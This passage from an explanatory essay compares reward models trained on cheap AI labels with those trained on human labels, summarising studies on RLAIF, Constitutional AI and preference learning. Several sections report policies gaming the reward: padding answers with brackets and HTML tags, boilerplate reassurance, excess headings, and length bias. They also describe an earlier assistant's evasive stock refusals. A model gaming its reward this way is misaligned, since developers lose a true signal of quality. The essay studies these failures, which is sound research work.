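# Training reward models on cheap automated labels instead of human labels

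## How labels become a reward, and what makes a label cheap

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in the later part of training large language models. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful, accurate or safe. The developer then has it answer many questions, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody knows how to write a program that computes "helpful and accurate", so the reward model learns to score answers from examples of good judgement, called labels.

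At first the labels came from people, which gave the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. A language model can make the same kind of judgement for about a cent, and much training now uses these automated judgements, called proxy labels. Each proxy label stands in for a target label, the judgement the developer wants, which usually comes from a careful person or a check against a known answer. Whether the substitution is worthwhile depends on what kinds of errors the proxy labels contain, how far a policy will exploit those errors during training, and whether a few expensive labels can later correct the reward model.

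### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons because people struggle to grade answers consistently. A labeller sees a question x and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, reported this difficulty with numerical grades and found that comparisons were almost as useful for training.

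The usual way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The reward model itself is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the labelled pairs:

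loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

If the winner is already one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If the winner trails by a point, the loss is 1.31, and the push on the two scores is nearly three times as strong. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labellers four answers at a time, to spread the time spent reading the question over more answers, and used the version of the formula for several options. The two-answer form is still in use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a family of reward models on 26 million pairs.

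The loss does not depend on where a label came from, and a wrong label affects the scores as much as a right one.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples n answers to a question and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n requires more computation and gives a higher score.

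Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a question, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. Without some restraint this process ends in incoherent text, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that training has made a hundred times more likely loses 0.46 points of reward. The average of the log term over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers and keeps them close to the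 kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are still meaningful.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the whole process with a known reward. They took a classifier that predicts whether a product review is positive, treated its output as the true reward, and used it in place of human labellers. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated picks, training through a reward model came close to training directly on the classifier's output. With human labels, they also had to deal with the reward model going out of date as the policy's answers moved away from those in the labelled set. For summaries of Reddit posts, they kept collecting fresh labels during training, and labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on labels of the starting model's answers. For simple matters of style, fresh labels made no difference. Where they do help, labelling costs continue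 throughout training, which is another reason to want cheap labels.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains an automated judge with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, again with a penalty for drift.

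### Where cheap labels come from

Developers have found several substitutes for a human labeller.

- A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade an answer or to choose between two. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, asked their judge 32 times about each pair, shuffled the order of the answers each time, and took the majority verdict.
- A written rubric breaks "good" into separate criteria that a judge can check one by one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, prints one for a request for five obscure museum artefacts. Its hard rules include that there are exactly five and that each comes from a different culture and period; its softer principles cover clarity and engaging language. Language models often write the rubrics too.
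- Sampled continuations suit problems with a known answer. To label one step of a solution, a program has a model finish the solution many times from that step and counts how often it arrives at the right answer. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe this as a way to avoid paying people to mark every step.
- A smaller model with a narrower job can stand in for a person, as the review classifier did above.
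- The model's own consistency can serve as a label. If most of its attempts at a question reach the same answer, the developer treats that answer as correct.

The review classifier also shows that a convenient substitute for human labels can produce a worse policy. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy to maximize the classifier's score and another on 5,000 human comparisons of how positive a text sounded. Labellers preferred the second policy's text 77% of the time. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, but the task was continuing passages from books, so it was a reasonable proxy for a slightly different target. Consistency is also an imperfect substitute for human labels. The judge that Banerjee and colleagues used returned its own majority verdict 91.9% of the time on general requests and 88.1% on summaries, but they caution that this stability does not show that the verdicts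 match human preferences.

A judge's labels can become the policy's reward in two ways. In distilled feedback, the judge labels a fixed set of comparisons, and a separate reward model trained on them supplies the reward. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of labelling by written principles, used distilled feedback for harmlessness. In direct feedback, the judge grades each answer during training, and its grade is the reward. Distilled feedback takes little compute because the judge labels each comparison only once, but the reward model adds its own mistakes and becomes outdated as the policy changes. Direct feedback avoids becoming outdated, as Zhong and colleagues note, but requires running a large model on every answer the policy produces.

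### What a label costs

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a leading language model costs less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55, which they get by dividing an older project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 items it produced. Their automated comparisons cost $0.0102 each for general requests and $0.0194 for summaries, including writing the conversations and candidate answers as well as judging them. At the lower human estimate, a human comparison costs about 130 times as much as an automated one for general requests.

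The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from 2022 crowd work and covers only labour. Expert labour would cost more. Simpler judgements cost less, whether a human or a model makes them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labelling a TikTok comment as hateful or harmless costs 8.3 cents with a human and 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2.

Banerjee and colleagues then fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on equal budgets of human or automated data, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A few hundred dollars of automated data took the models most of the way to their best results, and further spending added little. Human data barely helped at that price. On general requests it overtook the automated data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and on summaries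 it never caught up. Mixing the two in a $13,000 run mostly did worse than using the better source alone, although no run on automated data alone cost more than $1,000. With one of the models, mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons on summaries, against a best of 72% for automated data alone and 59% for human data alone.

These results are strong evidence that it makes sense to buy cheap data first. They are weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because the automated set also had different questions and answers from the human ones, and the models also learned to imitate the winning answers. In addition, a language model judged the results, and its judgments may resemble those of the language model that wrote the labels. The more useful finding is perhaps that adding more automated data eventually stopped improving performance. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the quality of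 that data, which came from one small generator and one judge.

### What developers say they use

Recent Anthropic documents describe a mixture of human and automated sources. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs Anthropic gives to crowd workers. In announcing its current constitution, the document that sets out the values it wants its models to have, Anthropic writes that Claude itself uses the text to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data for reinforcement learning, user feedback, and synthetic data from unreleased models.

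DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has moved further from human labels. It uses rules and test cases for tasks with checkable answers. For everything else, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has dropped the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Instead, the policy judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering, with what the report calls "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". This is an unusually pure form of direct feedback, since the same network produces the answers and scores them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though often with only partial documentation. GLM-5's developers, for example, define criteria such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues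 for their chat and role-playing data.

According to Lambert, NVIDIA falls between these two, combining human preferences from the labelling company Scale AI with feedback from language models. The Skywork team had people verify a small "gold" set, and language models that were shown the human-verified examples produced the much larger "silver" set. Lambert also reports that companies regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, which may explain why they publish so little about it. In another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he writes that the exact balance of human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

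### Why equal agreement can hide unequal damage

One way to check a proxy is to measure its agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which it matches the target label. Two proxies with the same agreement rate can have very different effects, because errors can be random or systematic. Random errors can't be predicted from any feature of the question or answer, while systematic errors recur with some feature, such as length or topic.

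Take a pair of answers where a share p of careful people would prefer A, and suppose that a proxy flips labels at random at rate e. The share of proxy labels in favour of A is then (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which simplifies to

e + (1 − 2e)p

If each label has a probability e = 0.2 of being flipped, an 80% preference for answer A becomes 68%. The gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher, as it does for any e below 0.5.

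More labels can make up for random errors. If a proxy flips a fraction e of its labels at random, every margin over 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to establish a margin grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)². At e = 0.2, that means about 2.8 times as many labels. At e = 0.45, it means a hundred times as many. With a price ratio of 130 to 1, even those would cost less than human labels, so random errors alone give little reason to avoid a proxy.

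Suppose a second proxy ranks four fifths of comparisons correctly and reverses the rest, for example wherever the worse answer sounds more confident. Where people have a clear favourite, its agreement rate is also 80%. But a reward model trained on its labels will learn to reverse the same fifth of comparisons, and more labels from this proxy will reinforce the error. Because the error is consistent, it is easy to learn, and the reward model could reach almost 100% accuracy on fresh labels from the second proxy. A reward model trained on the randomly flipped labels would reach about 80%, so a developer who checked only against proxy labels would choose the wrong model.

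Selection then makes systematic errors more common than they were in the labels. Suppose 5% of the policy's answers have a feature unrelated to quality, and the proxy always ranks those answers first but otherwise ranks correctly. In a random pair, exactly one answer has the feature 9.5% of the time, and it is the worse answer in half of those cases. The proxy's agreement rate is therefore about 95%, which would look excellent. But best-of-n picks an answer with the feature whenever at least one of the n answers has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 56% of the time for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64.

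Reinforcement learning can push the policy to produce the feature in every answer, and the drift penalty is a weak defence. Such a policy would make answers with the feature twenty times more likely, for which the penalty subtracts only 0.30 points of reward when β is 0.1. If the proxy adds more than that for the feature, always producing it increases total reward. Researchers call the result exploitation, meaning that the proxy reward rises because of the proxy's errors while true quality stalls or falls.

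### Known biases, and the yardsticks for finding them

Language-model judges have several well-documented biases. They may favour an answer for its position, length or neat formatting, and they tend to prefer answers in their own style, which Lambert calls self-preference bias. Chen and colleagues warn that a judge in training can use length and formatting as shortcuts and then write plausible criteria to justify them. Shuffling the order of the answers turns position bias into random error, but it doesn't help with length or style, because these belong to the answer itself and the policy can produce longer answers or more of the favoured style. Self-preference seems a particular risk when the policy is its own judge, as at DeepSeek.

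Measuring agreement with human labels is the cheapest way to check automated labels, but human errors limit how high agreement can go. If a person mislabels one comparison in five, a perfect judge would agree with them only 80% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues had two team members label 50 comparisons per task, and the two agreed on 80% for general requests and 60% for summaries. The language model that scored their experiments agreed with each person on 72% to 76% for general requests and 66% to 78% for summaries, so in this small sample it agreed with either person about as often as they agreed with each other.

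Held-out accuracy applies the same idea to the reward model by measuring how often it scores the labelled winner higher on unseen comparisons. It can also mislead. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that progress on RewardBench, the standard test of this, from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably carry over to newer tests, some of which use best-of-n selection. The human win rate is closer to what developers want because it measures how often people prefer the trained policy's answers to some alternative. True reward is available only in constructed experiments, where researchers decide in advance what counts as good, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their review classifier. It therefore shows exploitation most clearly, provided the constructed case resembles a real one.

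All of these measures depend on human judgement somewhere, and human labels contain both noise and bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are the reverse. Agreement rates confirm that human preferences are noisy. When the OpenAI researchers chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Guessing would give 25%. It is less clear that human preferences generally have little bias. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, the researchers' summarising model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick check that a summary was accurate. The labellers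 preferred these summaries even to ones that people had written, though not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

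## Google's comparison of AI and human labels for summaries and dialogue

Human labels may be noisy and AI labels biased, but a developer still needs to know which produce the better policy. Anthropic had trained on both kinds in Constitutional AI but had not compared them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper first posted in 2023, made that comparison. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

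The Google researchers kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the labels. For summaries, they used 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected. For dialogue, they used two Anthropic sets with more than 40,000 training comparisons each. People had picked the more helpful and honest reply in one set and the safer reply in the other. Every pair already had a human label, and the researchers used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to add a second. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy with each reward model, all starting from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. This isolates the effect of the labels better than the test by Banerjee and colleagues, whose human and automated sets also had different questions and answers.

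### How the labelling model produced a label

The prompt began with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. It then gave the text and the two candidate answers, and ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. This produced a soft label, such as 0.6 for answer 1 and 0.4 for answer 2.

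In some versions, the model first explained which answer was better and why, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers then added this explanation to the prompt before reading off the probabilities.

The order of the summaries affected the AI labels. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position 18% of the time, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so 56% of the time, nearly always the second. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If summary A gets a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, the label is 0.5, which means no preference. If it gets 0.9 and 0.7, the label is 0.8.

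The reward model learns from soft labels through a small extension of the usual loss. If q is the labelling model's probability for A, and d is the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B), then

loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = q, which means d = log(q / (1 − q)). The loss is therefore minimized by a gap between the scores of 0.41 for a label of 0.6, and 2.94 for a label of 0.95. With soft labels, the reward thus reflects the judge's uncertainty, whereas labels that recorded only the winner would keep pushing the scores apart, however close the decision had been.

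### Agreement with human labels, and the price

The researchers first tested prompts on samples of 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons per task. With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large matched the human label 78.0% of the time for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The summary figure is slightly above the 73% to 77% of summary comparisons on which OpenAI's human labellers had agreed with one another. It is probably somewhat inflated, though, because the summary sample contained only comparisons on which the human labeller had been highly confident, and these were presumably easier.

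Chain-of-thought prompting raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5% with short instructions, and from 77.4% to 78.0% with detailed ones. On dialogue, it raised agreement by about a percentage point with short instructions and made almost no difference with detailed ones. Worked examples improved agreement only for harmlessness, and using eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations also reduced agreement on summaries, to as low as 72.8%, so repeated votes, which Banerjee and colleagues later relied on, don't always improve labels.

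The size of the labelling model affected agreement with human labels far more than the prompt did. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for PaLM 2 Small and 62.7% for PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate is based on GPT-4's prices at the time, although PaLM 2 made the labels, and it covers presenting each pair in both orders and generating the explanation. The human estimate is based on Google Cloud's rates for annotation. At these prices, labelling all 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people. Human labels cost about 11 times as much as AI labels by this estimate, compared with 130 times in more recent ones.

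### What human raters preferred

Human raters ranked answers from the policy trained on AI labels, the policy trained on human labels and the baseline, which was the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. Three people assessed each item. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first policy won and, in brackets, an estimate of that share if the answers had been equally long.

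| Comparison in Lee and colleagues | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant before the researchers adjusted for length. Both trained policies wrote summaries averaging a little over 160 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and raters may favour longer summaries because they contain more. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner from the ratio of the lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal lengths. The adjustment removed more than half of the AI-label policy's lead over the baseline on summaries. The human-label policy's lead shrank just as much, so the two kinds of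 label still look equal, but both improved the policy less than the raw win rates suggest.

For harmlessness, the two replies in a pair were often equally safe, so raters marked each reply separately as harmful or harmless. They judged 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. The 12-point gap between AI and human labels was significant and widened slightly after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues don't explain why the AI labels did better here.

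The study could easily have missed a real gap of two or three points in the comparisons that came out as ties. Elsewhere in the study, a three-point difference between two win rates had a p-value of 0.07, just short of statistical significance.

Reward models trained on human labels predicted unseen human labels more accurately than those trained on AI labels, scoring 79.3% versus 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% versus 67.8% on helpfulness and 72.1% versus 69.7% on harmlessness. This is partly because the test labels came from the same labelling projects as the human labels used for training. Some of the extra accuracy may have come from learning those labellers' particular habits, which the raters in the final test may not have shared.

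A second experiment casts more doubt on the same measure, a reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels. The researchers trained two summary policies on AI labels that differed only in the prompt used to generate them. A detailed prompt with chain-of-thought produced labels that agreed with people slightly more often than those from a short prompt, 78.0% against 76.1%. However, the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate on held-out human labels, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Raters still preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, so a developer who chose the more accurate reward model would have ended up with the less preferred policy. The experiment compared only one pair of policies, but human raters, not another model, judged them.

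Training a single reward model on both AI and human labels didn't help. For summaries, it gave a win rate of 71% over the baseline, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test, and the difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggested that training on AI labels first and collecting human labels afterwards might work better, but they did not try it.

### Labellers no larger than the policy

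In the main experiment, a large model labelled answers for a small one. The researchers repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller, so that the labeller and the policy were the same size. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, three percentage points less than with the large labeller.

That is surprising for labels that agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. One possible explanation is that many of the errors were close to random. If all of them were, an error rate of 37% would shrink every margin by about three quarters, and the reward model would need roughly 15 times as many labels to compensate. The 92,000 comparisons may have been enough. Averaging the labels from the two orders would also have helped, because it moves the label towards 0.5 when the small model simply picked whichever response came second.

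Lee and colleagues then tried direct feedback, which they call direct RLAIF, with the labelling model grading each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers again use the probabilities instead of a single verdict:

s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i|y, x), summed over i = 1 to 10

If the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the grade is 7.5. The researchers then rescale the grade to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

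With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, direct feedback beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time, significantly more than the 68% for distilled feedback from the same model. When raters compared the two methods' summaries, they preferred those from direct feedback 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that direct feedback did better because it avoids the reward model's mistakes and doesn't become outdated. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The direct version also asked the judge for a grade instead of a comparison, which may have affected the results.

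Direct feedback doesn't remove the judge's own errors, though, and the policy can exploit them even without a reward model in between. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge with 1.5 billion parameters graded answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 1 to 5. The judge had the correct answer in its prompt, and its grade was the reward. Without any penalty to restrain the policy, the grades rose sharply, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early. The policy had begun to fill its answers with superfluous brackets and HTML tags. A drift penalty prevented the worst of this, as did the paper's own method, which penalises large gradients. The success of direct feedback at Google therefore depends on how strongly the policy was optimised against the judge's grades.

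### Whether the judge only passes on a stronger model's ability

In Google's main experiment, the labeller was much more capable than the policy. The policy may have improved because the labels passed on some of that ability. If so, training the policy to imitate answers written by the stronger model might work better. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

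The study started from an oddity in how developers trained open-source models at the time. They usually fine-tuned the models on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step brought large gains, but it was also the first time the models had learned anything from GPT-4.

The researchers took about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared three ways of training on them:

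- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions;
- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of them, then training with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%;
- fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all of them, with no preferences.

They did this with several open models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families, and repeated part of the work with Claude in place of GPT-4. They tested the results on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. The same model produced the preference labels and judged the test, which ought to favour training on preferences.

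Training on GPT-4's preferences after fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers typically raised the win rate by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 provided both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing.

In the final version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues report that Mistral 7B gained 14.4 points from DPO on GPT-4's preferences and about 20 points from imitating GPT-4's answers. They also tried a separate reward model with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model predicted unseen GPT-4 labels with 84% accuracy, but the policy gained at most 3.4 points. They suspect this was due to their limited computing budget.

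A toy example shows why imitation can win. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by true quality. The strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. The policy samples pairs of its own answers, and the labels on those pairs come from the true reward. After training, the probability of answer a is proportional to

π(a) · exp(r(a) / β)

where π is the starting policy and r the learned reward. With β = 0.1, as in the example, an answer that scores 0.3 higher than another becomes 20 times more likely relative to it. That doesn't help if its starting probability was practically zero. The policy improves but stays below one that merely copies the strong model, because its comparisons contain hardly any of the best answers.

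So we can learn little from this result about the quality of AI labels, since preference training still loses in the toy example, where the labels come from the true reward. The experiments also didn't include human labels, so they can't contradict Google's finding that the two kinds perform alike. Sharma and colleagues mainly criticize the choice of baseline. They show that a gain over a weakly fine-tuned model can overstate what preferences add, and that preferences may not be the best data to collect from a strong model. They also warn against extending the conclusion to human feedback, since people find it much easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones.

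The objection applies to part of Google's study. The summary baseline had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote, and raters preferred the trained policies' summaries to the Reddit users' about 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not test a policy fine-tuned on PaLM 2 Large's summaries, and such a policy might have done as well. But a stronger model's ability cannot explain their result for helpful dialogue with direct feedback, because the judge was the same model as the starting policy. Raters still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time.

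Later evidence also counts against the idea that AI preferences mainly transfer ability. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) started with the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model that had already learned from strong models' answers. The standard recipe then uses answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000. The researchers instead used answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. This raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the standard recipe, even though the 3-billion-parameter model itself scored only 57.5.

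These labels are about as cheap as labels can be, but they are often wrong about individual pairs, and they matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of them. Relabelling the same pairs with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, so using a better judge did not improve the overall result.

Geng and colleagues argue that a policy learns a direction of improvement from a comparison and can continue in that direction beyond either answer. In one test, they trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two, and the number of headings it wrote per answer rose from 5.9 to 81.1. Training it instead to imitate the three-heading answers lowered the number to 4.4. The mechanism that lets weak labels improve a strong policy can evidently also push the policy much further than intended. The method has limits on benchmarks too, where pairing answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers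 from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made the policy worse.

Two papers suggest why preferences might add something that imitation does not. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) finds most support for the view that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A reward model can then learn to check answers from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that the reward model scores highly. If so, the gains should be greatest where answers are hard to write but easy to judge. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes that a model already absorbs human values from its first training on internet text, and that a prompt with written principles draws them out as preferences. That would explain how a model can improve by training on its own labels, at least where the labels concern values. In both explanations, the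 labeller need not be stronger than the policy. The claim of pure transfer seems too strong, though it probably describes many open-source models of 2023 fairly well.

### How far the parity extends

Google's result holds for short summaries and ordinary assistant dialogue. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement once they adjusted for length. They advise against relying on AI labels in medicine, law and employment, where they would keep trained human experts as the standard.

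The finding also applies only to a limited amount of optimisation. The policies trained for eight passes over the data, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers then picked four high-reward versions of each policy, had a language model compare them with the baseline, read about a dozen answers themselves and kept the best version. This is sensible, but it tends to remove policies that have gone badly wrong, so the results are weak evidence of which labels would remain reliable under longer training. Policies trained on both kinds of label already showed small signs of exploiting the reward. Their summaries often ended in stray full stops and spaces, which the researchers deleted before the raters saw them.

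The human judgments in the comparison are less reliable than they may seem, particularly for harmlessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that labellers' inconsistencies in two human feedback datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Google's 12-point advantage for AI labels might therefore be larger or smaller with different labellers or raters.

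The choice of human dataset matters too. Banerjee and colleagues trained on the same OpenAI summaries, Anthropic dialogue data and two other human datasets, and found that one widely used source did much worse than another even after cleaning. Google also used equal numbers of AI and human labels. The human labels cost about 11 times as much, so its result doesn't show how the two would compare at equal spending.

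## Preference labels written from a constitution

Google's study was a controlled test of a method that Anthropic had published in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model partly on labels that a language model produced by applying a short list of written principles, called a constitution. These labels cost less than human labels and are easier to update. A developer who changes their mind about what counts as harmless can rewrite a principle and have the model label everything again, instead of buying new human labels.

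Writing preference labels from a constitution works only if the labels follow its principles. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is a good test because Anthropic's current constitution explicitly discourages it.

### How a principle becomes a label

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained only on human labels, often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For the new assistant, Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, all labeled by AI.

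They first had a helpful model answer provocative requests, criticise its own answers in light of a principle, and rewrite them. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced the starting policy. The labelling then went as follows:

1. The starting policy writes two answers to a request designed to elicit something harmful.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
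3. The labelling model reads some worked examples, the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked A and B.
4. The program turns the model's probabilities for A and B into a soft label, as Google later did.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the preferred response, probably because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

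The researchers also tried having the labelling model reason step by step before choosing. The model usually picked a winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave were almost always close to 0 or 1. Without a limit on these probabilities, the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Clamping them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% helped more. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model towards a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, while a label of 0.6 trains it towards a gap of only 0.41. The tighter clamp therefore preserves which answer the label favours but removes nearly all of the confidence. It can't correct a label that favours the wrong answer, so systematic errors remain in a weaker form.

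### What crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted about 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The policies trained on AI harmlessness labels were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness, and they were almost never evasive. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to make the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

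The policies differed in more than their labels, however. The crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections over equally harmless but evasive ones. The human training labels came from an earlier period, when the instructions did not penalise evasion, so the human-labelled policy learned a target that Anthropic later changed. That policy also started from a plain pre-trained model, without the fine-tuning on rewritten answers. These differences probably don't explain the whole advantage, since Google also found that AI labels gave better results on harmlessness when it changed only the labels.

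Policies trained for too long showed clear signs of exploiting the reward model. Some became overly harsh with users who made harmful requests. Others added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to these requests. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. Such reassurance presumably looks harmless whatever the question, so the reward model scored it well everywhere. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help. Using all 16 principles instead of one also made the reward model more robust.

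### How much of the label comes from the principle

A judge can give the right label without using the principle in its prompt. *C3AI* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on 50 handwritten examples covering ten principles. The model picked the intended answer 90.0% of the time when the prompt contained the matching principle, and 77.1% of the time when it contained one written for a different question. The paper's explanation, which is reasonable, is that most of the principles also applied to the other questions. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge followed the principle it was given.

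*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that different judges can produce different labels from the same constitution. A judge has to decide which principles matter, interpret vague wording and resolve conflicts, and it can use its own background preferences to do so.

### A positive weight on sycophancy

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, developed a way to see what a set of constitutional labels rewards. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour with its own scale. They kept 89 items, mostly those whose scores varied enough in their experiments to be informative. A response's reward is a weighted sum of its scores on these items:

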